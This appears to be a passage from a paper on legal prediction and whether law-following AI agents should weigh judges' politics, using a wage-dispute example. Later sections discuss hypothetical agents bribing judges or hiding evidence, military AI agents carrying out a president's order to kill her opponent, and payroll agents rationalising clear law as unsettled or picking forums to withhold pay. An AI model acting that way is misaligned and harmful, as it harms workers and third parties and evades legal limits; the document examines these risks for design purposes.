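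Leiter makes a similar case for the realists. He separates two kinds of scepticism about rules. One is the conceptual claim that law contains no rules, only decisions and predictions of them. The other is the empirical claim that rules do less to determine judges' decisions than judges say. Leiter agrees that Hart refuted the first but thinks the realists held only the second, and mainly about appealed cases. Critics have objected that he doesn't deal closely enough with the passages that gave the realists their reputation, and Frank's are hard to explain away.

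Leiter's definitions show why the realists needed more than a prediction theory. *Legal Formalism and Legal Realism* (Leiter 2010) describes formalists as claiming that the legitimate legal reasons available to a judge justify exactly one outcome. The realists denied this for many appeals, which required them to assume that some reasons are legitimate legal reasons and others are not. A realist who says that statute and precedent leave the face scan open is treating statute and precedent as law before any court has ruled.

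On this reading, the realists strongly support the second premise, that decisions depend partly on who decides, but give no support to the first. Etchemendy (2021), in *Legal Realism and Legal Reality*, draws a similar distinction. He concludes that the realists' criticism modestly weakens the orthodox view of how people can know the law but leaves intact the orthodox view of what the law is.

### A forecast as evidence of the law

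A forecast can be good evidence of the law even if it is not the law. Hart compares many legal predictions to the prediction that chess players will move the bishop diagonally. That prediction is reliable because the players accept the rule, so someone who didn't know the rule could learn a lot about it from a good forecaster. Courts generally try to apply the law, so a confident forecast that they will order an employer to pay is a reason to think the law requires the employer to pay.

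How much a forecast reveals about the law depends on what went into it. Suppose there is a right answer about the face scan, and that after reading the legal materials a lawyer thinks it equally likely to favour either side. These invented numbers give the same 75 and 35 percent chances of winning as before:

| Percent | DDD panel | RRR panel |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of ruling for the worker if the law requires pay | 90 | 60 |
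| Chance of ruling for the worker if it does not | 60 | 10 |
| Forecast of a ruling for the worker | 75 | 35 |
| Chance that the law requires pay, after the draw | 50 | 50 |
| Chance that the law requires pay, after a ruling for the worker | 60 | 86 |

The forecasts for the two panels are 40 points apart, but the lawyer's view of the law is the same whichever panel the worker draws, because a random draw of judges isn't evidence of what Congress meant by "work."

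The ruling is different, because judges are more likely to order payment if the law requires it. For the DDD panel, the calculation is

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.6

A ruling for the worker from an RRR panel raises the chance to 86 percent, because those judges would seldom rule that way without good legal grounds. A judge's politics therefore help a lawyer interpret a decision the judge has already made, just as knowing that a thermometer reads high helps someone judge the temperature. Before the judge decides, those politics are not evidence of what the law is.

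The table rests on the assumption that the law has an answer. If statute and precedent support both readings of "work" equally well, and no deeper principle favours either, there is no existing answer for a forecast to be evidence of. Hart thought such questions arise even about a legal system's most basic rules, where there may be "no answer—only answers" until a court picks one. A forecast then predicts the judges' choice, and their politics may account for much of its accuracy. Dworkin would say that the law almost never lacks an answer in this way, while Leiter would say that it often does in the cases people appeal.

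Votes can't show whether the law already had an answer in a particular case. A 2–1 decision could mean that one judge got the answer wrong or that the law didn't provide one. The judge-blind forecast of 55 percent for the worker could also reflect either a lawyer's doubt about what the law already requires or a nearly even choice that a court has yet to make.

If the court does make that choice, it will normally apply its answer to shifts the worker has already done, so the company may owe back pay under a reading that nobody could have shown to be correct on payday. Hart accepted that when the law is unsettled in this way, a lawyer can often offer nothing more useful than "a guarded prediction of what the courts will do".

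## How courts and lawyers treat the identity of the judge when they predict

Some people predict courts' decisions as part of their job. Federal judges predict how state supreme courts would read state law, government lawyers advise officials on questions that may never reach a court, and tax advisers estimate whether a deduction would survive a challenge. Their rules generally leave out the judge's identity when someone has to say what the law requires. Some exclude it openly, and others don't mention it. Lawyers generally do consider it when they tell a client how much risk she is running.

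### Federal judges predicting state law

Suppose the call-centre worker also claims that the company broke her contract under Tennessee law by not paying her for the four minutes. A federal court can hear this claim together with her federal one, but under *Erie Railroad v. Tompkins* (1938) it must apply state law as set by the state's legislature and highest court. If the Tennessee Supreme Court has never ruled on the point, the federal judge must predict how it would rule. Lawyers call this prediction an "Erie guess".

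Clerkin (2021) collected cases in which federal judges predicted changes in state law. A federal judge normally looks first to decisions of the state's highest court, then to those of its other appellate courts. Many of these predictions involve little more than applying the law. But a judge who believes the state's highest court would depart from its own precedent can follow that prediction, even when the precedent seems directly on point.

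The best-known lists of sources for predicting state law leave open whether a change in the state high court's membership can support a belief that the court would rule differently. In *West v. American Telephone & Telegraph* (1940), the Supreme Court told federal judges to follow a state's intermediate appellate court unless "other persuasive data" convinced them that the state's highest court would rule differently. The Third Circuit's list in *McKenna v. Ortho Pharmaceutical* (1980) includes state precedents, analogous decisions, scholarly works and "any other reliable data". If a governor had just replaced two of Tennessee's five justices, a lawyer could argue that this was reliable data, but the specific sources the Third Circuit names are all legal writing.

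The best argument for considering who the state's justices are is the purpose of *Erie*, which is to give the worker the same result in federal court as in state court. If new justices are plainly going to abandon a precedent, a federal judge who keeps applying it may defeat that purpose. The state's justices can't correct her, because nobody can appeal from a federal court to a state court.

This argument leaves out how the state's own courts work. A Tennessee trial judge would have to apply the old precedent until the state supreme court overruled it, so the worker would get the new rule only if her case reached that court, and most cases end much earlier. A federal judge who predicted the justices' votes would therefore treat her differently from most people with the same claim in state court.

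Federal judges can often avoid guessing how a state's highest court would rule by certifying the question to that court. The Tennessee Supreme Court, like many others, accepts certified questions of state law from federal courts, and its current justices then answer them.

### Following a precedent that looks doomed

Lower federal courts have much less freedom when the precedent comes from the US Supreme Court. The leading case is *Rodriguez de Quijas v. Shearson/American Express* (1989). In *Wilko v. Swan* (1953), the Court had held that investors could not agree in advance to arbitrate claims under the Securities Act instead of suing. In 1987, it allowed such agreements under a related statute with an identically worded clause. When the investors in *Rodriguez de Quijas* sued their broker, the Fifth Circuit decided that the newer cases had reduced *Wilko* to "obsolescence" and enforced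 their agreement to arbitrate.

The Fifth Circuit had forecast correctly. The Supreme Court overruled *Wilko* by five votes to four and affirmed the judgment, but said that the Fifth Circuit should have followed *Wilko*. If a precedent applies directly, a lower court must follow it even if it "appears to rest on reasons rejected in some other line of decisions", and leave overruling it to the Supreme Court. John Paul Stevens, writing for the dissenters, agreed on this point and called the Fifth Circuit's approach "an indefensible brand of judicial activism". He listed seven district courts that had also deviated from *Wilko* after the 1987 ruling.

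Knowing which party's president appointed each justice would have helped little in forecasting this result. Four of the seven Republican appointees and one of the two Democratic appointees voted to overrule. Stevens thought votes in such a case depended less on the policy at stake than on a justice's view of the lawmaking roles of Congress and the Court.

Counting votes was more tempting in *Agostini v. Felton* (1997). *Aguilar v. Felton* (1985) had barred New York City from sending public school teachers into religious schools to give remedial lessons. In 1994, five sitting justices said in separate opinions in another case that the Court should reconsider or overrule *Aguilar*. The city then asked the lower courts to lift the order against it, and they refused.

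The Supreme Court overruled *Aguilar*, again by five votes to four, but held that the lower courts had been right to refuse. The stated views of five justices had not by themselves changed the law. The Court repeated the 1989 rule and added, in a passage that Election Law Blog quotes, that other courts should not conclude that its recent cases have overruled an earlier one "by implication". A lower court therefore can't disregard a directly applicable precedent on the basis of a judge-blind forecast from newer opinions, as the Fifth Circuit tried to do, or a count of the justices.

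In 2020, the Sixth Circuit applied the rule in the case of an Ohio teacher who objected to having a union as her exclusive representative. In an opinion excerpted on The Volokh Conspiracy, a law blog, the panel quoted recent Supreme Court language in her favour and said one might think she should win. But it ruled against her because an older precedent controlled the case.

A Fifth Circuit panel was less restrained in *Hopwood v. Texas* (1996). It held that the University of Texas law school could not consider race in order to admit a diverse class, although Justice Lewis Powell's opinion in *Regents of the University of California v. Bakke* (1978) had said that universities could. Levinson's paper *Hopwood* quotes the circuit's chief judge, who complained that the panel's opinion "purports to overrule a Supreme Court decision". The panel argued that this part of Powell's opinion wasn't binding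 because no other justice had joined it.

The forecast in *Hopwood* proved wrong in 2003, when the Supreme Court, with the same nine justices as in 1996, upheld the use of race in admissions at the University of Michigan's law school. Twenty years later, a Court with mostly new members ruled against race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina, consistent with the forecast.

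It is unclear how lower courts should read decisions without a majority opinion, a question raised in *Hughes v. United States* (2018). According to The Volokh Conspiracy, Chief Justice John Roberts used the argument in that case to forcefully defend the idea that lower courts should predict how higher courts will rule. The blog calls his remarks surprising, given what the Court had said before.

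The face-scan dispute also falls outside the rule, because the rule covers only precedents that apply directly, and none does here. So *Agostini* does not forbid a Sixth Circuit judge to ask how the Supreme Court would read the word "work". Whether she should do so depends on the broader argument about prediction.

### Caminker's defence and Dorf's objection

Bradley and Grove (2025), in *Disfavored Supreme Court Precedent in the Lower Federal Courts*, describe two views of a lower court's job. On the prediction model, it decides a case as it expects the current Supreme Court would. On the authority model, it treats the Court's existing decisions as the law and doesn't speculate. Evan Caminker, who called these the "proxy" and "precedent" models in *Precedent and Prediction* (1994), defended prediction under certain narrow conditions. The general case for it can be put like this:

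1. The Supreme Court has the last word on what federal law means.
2. If a lower court rules as the Supreme Court would not, either the Supreme Court reverses it, at the parties' expense, or the ruling stands only because the Court never reviewed it.
3. Lower courts can sometimes tell how the Supreme Court would rule.
4. In those cases, they should rule the same way.

The risk of reversal adds little to this argument, since the Supreme Court reviews so few cases. Bradley and Grove also cite an empirical study suggesting that fear of reversal is not the main reason appeals judges follow the Supreme Court. Equal treatment is a better reason to predict. If the Supreme Court would order pay for the four minutes, it seems unfair to pay only the rare worker whose case gets that far.

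The third premise is the weakest. In 2023, one might reasonably have predicted from recent decisions that the Court would abandon a 1980 precedent letting people sue to enforce certain federal regulatory statutes, but eight justices kept it. The Court's membership may also change before a case arrives. Suppose five justices would overrule a precedent and each has a 4 percent chance of leaving in any year. The chance that all five are still there after three years is

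0.96¹⁵ ≈ 0.54

A replacement may share the old justice's view, but the lower court doesn't know that when it rules. Most wrong predictions would also go uncorrected.

Michael Dorf's objection, in *Prediction and the Rule of Law* (1995), would hold even if the forecasts were accurate. Going by what Bradley and Grove quote from him, it has this structure:

1. A court that decides by prediction treats the law as the sum of the views of whoever happens to sit on the higher court.
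2. The rule of law depends on treating law as something more than that, "an impersonal, ideal whole".
3. Deciding by prediction therefore undermines the rule of law.

The first premise fits a court that counts votes much better than it fits a forecast that ignores who the judges are. Thomas Reavley, a Fifth Circuit judge, used such a forecast in interpreting the Packers and Stockyards Act, a 1921 statute on the livestock and poultry trade. In a passage that appears in *Against the Rule of Judges* (Reavley and Killian, 2023), he asks how an informed person would predict the court's decision. That person would look at other circuits' opinions, the statute's background and nearly nine decades of rulings that Congress had left alone. Reavley insists that judges must not let personal preferences or private notions of justice affect their decisions.

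Reavley's imaginary forecaster knows the evidence and the precedents but nothing about the panel. Someone who had also read the voting studies would want to know the judges' names, but Reavley's method works as a guide for judges only because the forecaster doesn't have them. Without the names, the method is close to ordinary legal interpretation with a strong preference for continuity, and Dorf's objection has much less force against it.

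A supporter of the attitudinal model would reject Dorf's second premise and call the impersonal whole a fiction. Bradley and Grove accept that justices' preferences may influence their votes, but they answer that many people built the Court's doctrines over more than two centuries, so those doctrines are more than the views of the current nine justices. This answer is persuasive for a field with a long line of cases, but less so for a new question, where there may be little doctrine to appeal to.

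They also think prediction would deprive the Supreme Court of useful analysis. It would be like asking a friend what you should do and hearing only what she expects you to do.

Bradley and Grove would let lower courts give a precedent less weight only if binding Supreme Court decisions have criticised or narrowed it. The Court's silence about the precedent wouldn't be enough, and neither would remarks in separate opinions. In one such opinion in 2023, Neil Gorsuch, joined by two other justices, advised lower courts to leave a doctrine about states' right to sue "on the shelf". Bradley and Grove also reject discounting a precedent because the president and the Senate have used appointments to shift the Court, since that would mean counting expected votes.

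Other scholars would let lower courts consider who the justices are. Margaret Kniffin wrote in 1982, before the Supreme Court had forbidden such predictions, that lower courts could take account of changes in the Court's membership. Richard Re suggested in 2023 that they might confidently revise their view of the law when a new median justice has already taken a position directly against a past decision. His proposal would use a justice's record of legal positions, not the party of the president who appointed her. Bradley and Grove sampled appeals court decisions on three doctrines and found that, in practice, lower courts rarely try to predict what the Supreme Court will do.

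Temporary orders may be an exception. *The Foreshadow Docket* observes that a lower court deciding whether to grant a stay or an injunction seems to have to guess at a future decision. Under *Hollingsworth v. Perry* (2010), the Supreme Court's test for a stay while a party seeks its review requires a reasonable probability that four justices will vote to take the case and a fair prospect that a majority will reverse. The Court also considers whether the applicant would suffer irreparable harm without the stay. This test would be difficult to apply without thinking about particular justices. But a stay only settles who bears the risk while the case is pending, and the court must still decide the legal question afterwards.

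### The government's best view of the law

The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel gives legal advice that controls what executive branch officials do. Its memorandum *Best Practices for OLC Legal Advice and Written Opinions* (2010) tells its lawyers to give their "best understanding of what the law requires", rather than an advocate's defence of what the administration wants. On constitutional questions, they should look to the text, history, structure and purpose of the Constitution and to judicial and executive precedents. On other questions, they should start from the relevant texts and interpret them with the traditional tools. They should ordinarily give great weight to the office's past opinions.

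The memorandum doesn't mention predicting how courts will rule. But the office must give "its view of the correct answer on the law", and the politics of judges who haven't yet ruled aren't evidence of what that answer is. The office is also frequently asked about questions of first impression that the courts are unlikely to resolve, so there would often be no ruling to predict, and its advice can be the final word. It generally avoids questions likely to arise in pending or imminent lawsuits involving the United States, where a forecast would be most useful.

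Lawyers who leave judges' politics out of their predictions can still be influenced by other politics. Robert Bauer, who was Barack Obama's White House counsel, argues that the "best view" standard does not accurately describe how presidents get legal advice in national security crises. Goldsmith's *Executive Branch Crisis Lawyering* connects this criticism to episodes such as a dispute over the War Powers Resolution, which limits how long a president can keep forces in hostilities without approval from Congress. In that dispute, the president's reading prevailed although it was not the "best" one. If no court is likely to review the advice, the client's wishes may threaten its accuracy more than any judge's politics.

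### Substantial authority in tax law

US tax law deals with unsettled questions in more detail. A taxpayer who substantially understates her income tax owes the missing tax plus a 20 percent penalty. For an individual, an understatement is substantial if it exceeds both $5,000 and 10 percent of the correct tax. An ordinary item does not count towards the penalty if there was "substantial authority" for how she reported it. The Treasury regulation, *§ 1.6662-4 Substantial understatement of income tax*, explains this standard.

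In one of the regulation's examples, a taxpayer reported $2,734 in tax when the correct figure was $12,339, an understatement of $9,605. The taxpayer had substantial authority for leaving out $5,300 of income. The regulation therefore treats the return as if it had included that income, which reduces the understatement to $8,163 and the penalty by about $288. The taxpayer still owes the tax on the $5,300, because substantial authority excuses the mistake only from the penalty.

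The test requires the legal authorities for a position to be substantial in relation to those against it, and both sides of a question can meet it. A position can meet the test without having a better-than-even chance of being upheld. The taxpayer's own beliefs are irrelevant.

The chance of an audit is irrelevant too. Suppose a deduction has a 40 percent chance of surviving if the tax authorities challenge it, but they audit only 5 percent of such returns. The chance that the taxpayer will ever have to pay is

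0.05 × 0.6 = 0.03

Holmes's bad man would care about the 3 percent, but the regulation doesn't let him count the 95 percent chance of escaping an audit as support for his position.

The substantial authority standard in federal tax law provides no way to take account of judges likely to favor a position. Only listed types of authority count, including statutes, regulations, treaties, court cases, Internal Revenue Service rulings and certain congressional documents. Articles and lawyers' opinions are not on the list, although the sources they rely on may be. The weight of an authority depends on its relevance, its persuasiveness and the type of document. A well-reasoned reading of the statute can be enough on its own to meet the standard.

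A taxpayer's residence matters only because it determines which precedents are binding. If the Ninth Circuit has approved a deduction, a taxpayer in Arizona has substantial authority for it, because that court's precedents control her case. A taxpayer in Tennessee, which is in the Sixth Circuit, has to weigh the ruling against any contrary authorities. Whether Sixth Circuit judges tend to favour taxpayers doesn't affect the strength of her position.

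A stricter test for some tax-avoidance transactions leaves more room for argument about whether the judge's identity matters. The taxpayer must reasonably believe that her position is more likely than not correct. Under the statute (reprinted by OpenJurist), this belief must relate solely to her "chances of success on the merits" and ignore the chances that she will avoid an audit or settle. Estimating her chances of success means forecasting what a court would do, and the statute doesn't mention judges among the things she must ignore. However, it also requires her belief to rest on the facts and law that exist when she files, which suggests that Congress had in mind the strength of her legal argument rather than the makeup of the court.

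### What private lawyers tell clients

Private lawyers talk to clients about the judge, and their professional rules allow it. The American Bar Association's Model Rule 2.1, the basis for the rules in most states, requires lawyers to give candid advice and lets them discuss moral, economic, social and political factors as well as law. If the judge in a wage case usually sides with employers, a client deciding whether to settle would want to know. Companies that sell judge profiles depend on lawyers wanting this information.

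Suppose the call centre faces a claim for $200,000 in back pay. If the earlier estimates from cases of first impression also apply to a trial judge, the worker has a 62 percent chance of winning before a moderately liberal judge and a 48 percent chance before a moderately conservative one. The company's expected loss is $124,000 with the first judge and $96,000 with the second. Its lawyer could reasonably advise it to offer up to $28,000 more to settle if the more liberal judge has the case, even though the lawyer would read the statute the same way in both cases.

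Other parts of a lawyer's job don't depend on who the judge is. Under Model Rule 3.3, she must tell the court about controlling authority directly against her client if the other side hasn't mentioned it, however sympathetic the judge may be. Model Rule 1.2 forbids her to help with conduct she knows is criminal or fraudulent, though she can explain its legal consequences. In business deals, lawyers write opinion letters, which by convention give a professional judgment about how a state's highest court would resolve a question. The judgment is about the court as an institution, so it normally doesn't take into account who the judges are.

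A lawyer can easily separate advice about risk from advice about legality once somebody has sued and the client is asking about settlement. Before payday, the manager may just ask whether the company can start counting paid time after the face scan. If the lawyer answers that the company would probably win in the Sixth Circuit, she is describing its risk, but he may think she is saying that the practice is legal.

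## Should a law-following AI weigh who will decide?

A manager who hears that the company would probably win in the Sixth Circuit still has to decide how to run the payroll. An AI agent that makes the same forecast may run the payroll seconds later, so its designers have to decide in advance whether it should treat a forecast about judges as a reason to act.

### What the proponents say

O'Keefe and colleagues come closest to an answer. They favour prediction partly because American lawyers widely accept that courts have the job of saying what the law is. They add that prediction can be a reasonable way to act under uncertainty even if the prediction theory is wrong about what law is. A designer could therefore accept all of Hart's objections to that theory and still build an agent that uses forecasts.

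O'Keefe and colleagues also see difficulties with predicting rulings. A court may never rule on the question, as with many questions put to the Office of Legal Counsel. An agent might also count on its own power to change the result by bribing or intimidating a judge, hiding evidence, lying under oath or persuading the president to issue a pardon. O'Keefe and colleagues would not let the agent consider these methods, because they may sway a case without bearing on whether the conduct was legal.

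They compare this limit with the Erie guess. A federal judge would plainly be wrong to base her guess on the fact that the state court's swing justice is easily bribed, an example they take from the law professor Stephen Sachs. They conclude that an agent's predictions should be "similarly constrained", but they don't say whether the agent may consider the swing justice's politics. A judge can't cite either her politics or a bribe as a legal reason for her ruling. But a judge who takes a bribe is breaking the law, while a conservative judge may be reading it in good faith.

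For contested law, Kolt and colleagues look to the legal system's own tools, such as precedent and the accepted rules for reading statutes, and do not propose acting on forecasts of courts. They also suggest that an AI system might adopt Hart's internal point of view, accepting law as a standard for its conduct rather than just trying to avoid sanctions. This tends to support a judge-blind design, since the judges' names matter most to someone who is trying to avoid sanctions. But Kolt and colleagues do not discuss judges' politics, and they leave open whether a system should follow a statute's text or its purpose.

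According to the workshop record that Lawfare published, judgment prediction may be useful but is "not the whole picture", because the legal system also depends on explanations. Participants discussed argument graphs, which are diagrams that link each step of a legal argument to the conclusion it supports. A graph for the face scan would include the statute and the fact that the company requires the scan, but it would have no obvious place for the president who appointed the judge. *Law-Following AI 1* has an earlier definition, in which the agent complies with laws "using legal interpretative techniques". Few lawyers would count looking up a judge's party as a legal interpretative technique.

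These remarks point towards ignoring the judges, but none of them rules out a judge-weighted agent.

### The case for counting the judges

The argument for a judge-weighted agent has three premises:

1. A law-following agent should avoid acts that are too likely to be illegal.
2. When the law is unsettled, a court's likely ruling is the best evidence of whether an act is illegal.
3. Information about the judges' politics improves the forecast of that ruling.
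4. So the agent should use that information.

The first premise is close to a definition, though someone has to decide what "too likely" means. O'Keefe and colleagues, who are open to some legal risk, refer only to "undue risk". In the face-scan case, if the agent wrongly pays for the 20 minutes a week, the company loses $2.42 per worker, but if it wrongly withholds the pay, each worker loses that amount and the company has broken the law. An agent might therefore reasonably pay once the chance that withholding is illegal reaches 30 percent, although the examples below use 50 percent for simplicity.

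Judges' politics do help predict how they will rule, but they matter little on payday, when nobody knows which judges will be on the panel. Reversing the majority on a 12-judge court changed the forecast by 7 points with the invented panel rates and by about 1 point with Cohen's.

The argument fails because a fact can change the forecast without being evidence of what the law requires. In the earlier example, drawing a DDD panel instead of an RRR panel raised the worker's chances by 40 points, but the draw was not evidence about whether the law requires pay.

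A supporter of judge-weighting can reply that some legal questions have no answer until a court picks one, as Hart accepted, and that the court's choice will normally apply to past shifts too. If so, an agent that wants to avoid acts the courts will later call illegal has good reason to use everything that helps predict that choice. The worker also has an interest in an accurate prediction, since she may never sue for the money.

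This reply works only for questions that have no answer, and the agent usually can't tell those apart from questions whose answer is hard to find. It also changes the agent's task, because if the law permits both readings on payday, the agent breaks no existing rule by following either. It could then choose on other grounds, such as which mistake would be easier to repair.

Another argument for considering who will decide rests on judges' authority. Prediction appeals to O'Keefe and colleagues because certain officials have the power to interpret the law. Those officials are the judges now in office, and elected presidents chose them, often in the hope of shifting the law. A forecast that ignores who the judges are relies partly on how retired or dead judges tended to rule, so it might seem to disregard a lawful way for voters to influence the courts.

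But a new judge changes the law by deciding cases and giving reasons, not merely by being appointed. If thousands of agents act on her expected vote before she casts it, she has in effect decided a dispute that nobody brought to her, without hearing either side.

### Duties that change with appointments

Critics of judge-weighting can turn this point into an argument of their own:

1. Whether an act is legal today depends on the facts and on the law in force today.
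2. The appointment of a judge changes neither.
3. A judge-weighted agent may refuse an act the day before an appointment and perform it the day after.
4. So the agent is following something other than the law.

This is close to Dorf's complaint about lower courts that try to predict the Supreme Court. A defender of judge-weighting could answer that only the agent's estimate has changed, not the duty. Lawyers often change their estimates too, for instance after reading a good article about an old statute. But the lawyer learns an argument about what the statute means from the article, which the appointment doesn't provide. For the call-centre staff, this distinction also makes little practical difference, because the agent's estimate determines whether they get paid.

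The defender could also say that such reversals would be rare. Suppose an agent's forecasts on unsettled questions are spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent, and it acts whenever the chance of illegality is below 50 percent. With the invented rates, the forecast moves by about 3.5 points when a seat passes from one party's appointee to the other's, so the agent would reverse itself on about 35 questions in 1,000. With Cohen's rates, it would reverse itself on about six. That makes the problem smaller, but nobody could give the people affected a legal reason for the reversal.

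A more radical answer is to reject the critics' second premise. Someone who accepts the attitudinal model might say that when no statute or precedent controls, there is no "law in force" beyond what the judges prefer, so a new judge does change the law. If that is right, the agent has nothing better to follow than the judges' preferences. But its developer should describe it as an agent that predicts judges, because calling it law-following would suggest that it has found a rule.

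### The payroll under five conditions

Suppose the agent pays for the scan whenever it puts the chance of a ruling for the worker at 50 percent or more. The invented panel rates give a judge-blind forecast of 50.5 percent, so a judge-blind agent pays.

Suppose the company has call centres in two circuits, and neither circuit has a precedent on face scans. Republican presidents appointed seven of the 12 judges in one circuit and five of the 12 in the other, which gives judge-weighted forecasts of 49.5 and 56.5 percent. A judge-weighted agent withholds the pay in the first circuit and pays in the second, although the same federal statute governs both. If the second call centre were in Arizona, where the imagined Ninth Circuit ruling is binding, an agent of any design would have to pay there, and the difference in treatment would come from the law.

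Suppose a Democratic appointee replaces one Republican appointee in the seven–five circuit. The forecast rises from 49.5 to 53 percent, and an agent that withheld the pay last Friday pays it this Friday. If a worker asks why last week's four minutes were treated differently, the only true answer is that the court has a new judge, who has not read a brief about face scans and may never hear a case about them.

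A panel that is likely to ignore clear text creates a worse problem. Suppose the manager tells the agent to pay $6 an hour, and the agent predicts that the available judges would side with the company whatever the statute says. If the agent relies on that forecast, it will pay less than the legal minimum and become the AI henchman that O'Keefe and colleagues want to prevent. Designers could avoid this by letting the agent consider judges only when the law is unsettled. But the agent would then have to decide whether the law is unsettled, and if it was trained to please its manager, it might decide that clear law is unsettled when that suits the manager. O'Keefe and colleagues recognise a version of this problem when they ask how to tell a good-faith reading of the law from a rationalisation.

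O'Keefe and colleagues describe one fictional scenario in which a president in 2032 orders a team of military AI agents to assassinate her election opponent, and the agents hack his campaign bus and steer it off a bridge. They note that, on a disputed reading of *Trump v. United States* (2024), the president might be immune from prosecution, but her order would still be unlawful. An agent that considered only whether a court would convict her might find little reason to refuse.

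Politics can also make an act look safer or riskier than it would on the legal materials alone. If Republican presidents appointed ten of the 12 judges, the forecast chance of a ruling for the worker falls to 40.2 percent, and withholding the pay looks safer. If Democratic presidents appointed ten, it rises to 67.5 percent, and withholding looks riskier. Many people would think worse of an employer who relies on friendly judges to keep wages he may owe than of one who pays a few dollars extra because he fears hostile ones.

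Finally, the agent may be able to choose which court will decide. Suppose it also drafts the employment contracts and can lawfully specify where workers must sue. If the agent weighs judges' politics, moving lawsuits from the five–seven circuit to the seven–five circuit would lower its estimate of the chance that withholding the pay is illegal from 56.5 to 49.5 percent. It could then withhold the pay and still satisfy its rule against illegal acts.

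O'Keefe and colleagues' reason for excluding bribes also applies to choosing a court, even though that choice is often lawful and bribing a judge never is. The choice of court affects the outcome without affecting whether the scan is work. A sensible rule would be that an agent's own choice of forum can't change its estimate of legality unless the choice also changes which law applies.

An agent that files lawsuits for a client is in a different position, because looking for a favourable court is an ordinary part of a lawyer's job. A lawyer needs time to find, say, a one-judge division with a receptive judge, but an agent could compare every available courthouse in seconds, even for a claim too small to justify a lawyer's fee. Forum shopping could therefore become much more common. Preventing the agent from considering who the judge is would be an awkward remedy, because the client has a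 legitimate interest in knowing the odds. Assigning cases randomly among all the judges in a district would leave the agent much less to exploit.

### Five designs

Designers have more choices than to count the judges fully or ignore them:

| Design | What it gets right | What it gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Judge-blind | Gives the same answer wherever the same law applies, and can explain it in legal terms | Forecasts rulings slightly less well, and may absorb judges' politics unnoticed |
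| Judge-weighted | Forecasts rulings best | Changes its answer with appointments and can benefit from choosing its court |
| Judges count only towards caution | Never treats friendly judges as permission | Refuses too much, and follows whichever party's judges are stricter |
| Judges only widen uncertainty | Flags contested questions without favouring either party | Still needs another way to decide |
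| Separate reports of legality and litigation risk | Gives a human both kinds of information without mixing them | Takes time, and the human may care only about the risk |

Kieffaber describes an extreme form of the judge-blind idea in *Predictability, AI, and Judicial Futurism*. He imagines a new republic in 2030 in which human legislators write the laws and a language model called Judge.AI applies them. A citizen can type in what she plans to do and learn exactly how the model would rule if she did it and were prosecuted, so the call-centre manager could get an answer just by asking.

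Kieffaber distinguishes this kind of predictability from that of a despot who always rules in his own interest. The despot may be easy to forecast, but he can change his mind whenever he likes, while a written text stays fixed. This is a good reason to be wary of forecasts based on judges' politics, which concern what officials are likely to want rather than what a rule requires. But Judge.AI's advance answers are reliable only because the same machine will later decide the case. A payroll agent in Tennessee has no authority to decide cases, and the human judges who do may read the statute differently.

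Ignoring the judges also doesn't make an agent politically neutral, because its designers still have to decide how it reads statutes. In the United States, whether a judge favors a statute's text or its purpose tends to correlate with the judge's politics. The workshop record raises this choice and notes that agents would apply it automatically and on a large scale.

Judges' politics could also enter through the training data. The workshop participants worried that an AI system might learn, without being told to, to use a stand-in for a person's sex when deciding whether to refuse a request. Similarly, a supposedly judge-blind agent might learn that certain circuits, years or writing styles go with certain rulings. Developers could test for this by swapping the judges' names and appointing parties in the agent's materials and checking whether its answer changes. The test would catch direct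 use of the names but not everything the agent had learned from the circuit's past decisions.

An agent that ignores judges' identities entirely also discards some useful evidence, because a past ruling for workers is stronger evidence of what the law requires if Republican appointees made it. The agent would do better to consider who decided past cases when it weighs rulings that don't bind it, and to ignore who might decide the next case.

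An agent that considers judges' politics only when doing so makes it more cautious would use whichever forecast gives the higher chance of illegality. In the circuit with ten Democratic appointees out of 12, that is the 67.5 percent forecast that accounts for the judges, and in the circuit with ten Republican appointees, it is the 50.5 percent forecast that ignores them. The agent would pay the workers in both circuits, which seems right when paying them costs so little.

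In other areas the results are less attractive. In the cases that Sunstein and colleagues studied, panels of three Democratic appointees upheld affirmative action plans more than twice as often as panels of three Republican appointees. A university's agent that took account of who the judges would be only when that made it more cautious would have followed the Republican appointees, while the payroll agent follows the Democratic ones. Under this rule, each party's judges could in effect forbid whatever they disliked.

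Refusing to act is not always safe. The workshop record gives the example of an autonomous weapon that endangers the allies who rely on it by wrongly refusing to engage a lawful target. A hospital's AI agent might break one law by releasing a patient's records and another by withholding them.

If the agent uses information about judges only to widen its uncertainty, it keeps the estimate it made without that information but notes how much the answer depends on the panel. For the face scan, the invented rates for RRR and DDD panels are 40 points apart. For a wage of $6 an hour, the spread should be close to zero. A wide spread could prompt the agent to read more, or to ask a human before acting.

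How the designer measures the spread matters. The standard deviation of the forecast across possible panels is

√(s₀(r₀ − F)² + s₁(r₁ − F)² + s₂(r₂ − F)² + s₃(r₃ − F)²)

where s is again each panel type's chance of being drawn, r its chance of ruling for the worker, and F the forecast. This comes to about 10 points with seven Republican appointees and 11 with five, so reversing the majority hardly affects it. With ten Republican appointees, however, it falls to between 6 and 7 points, because most panels then look alike. The agent would ask for help less often just because one party dominated the court. The simple gap between RRR and DDD panels avoids this, since it doesn't depend on the local court's membership.

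For a single decision, a 50.5 percent chance is the same however much the panels differ. The spread between panels can therefore help the agent decide when to ask, but not what to do if nobody is available. It could also be misleading if one party's judges were expected to ignore a clear statute, because the spread would be wide even though the law was settled. Before using the spread, the agent should conclude from the legal materials that the question is open.

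With separate reports, the agent might tell the manager that it sees a 55 percent chance that the scan legally counts as work, and that the company has about an even chance of winning a lawsuit in the Sixth Circuit. A careful lawyer would answer this way, and tax law similarly separates a position's legal merits from the chance of an audit. The manager can use the second figure to plan for a lawsuit or consider a settlement.

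He can also use it to decide whether breaking the law is worth the risk. So the design still needs a rule that only the legality estimate determines what the agent itself will do. The rule matters even more in government, where the litigation risk may be close to zero because no court will review the order.

In the best-supported combination of these designs, the AI would use a legality estimate that ignores future judges to decide whether to act, ask a human when different panels would probably reach very different answers and the stakes justify the delay, and report litigation risk separately to people with a legitimate use for it. On payday, this would reduce accuracy very little.

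### When many agents share one forecast

When thousands of employers rely on the same forecast, a small change in it can affect all their workers at once. Suppose 10,000 employers in one circuit use face scans, and each has 100 workers in the same position as the call-centre staff. If the employers ask their own lawyers, some lawyers will advise them to pay and others will not. If they all use the same AI agent, the million workers will get nothing for the scan with a forecast of 49.5 percent, and about $2.4 million a week in total with a forecast of 50.5 percent.

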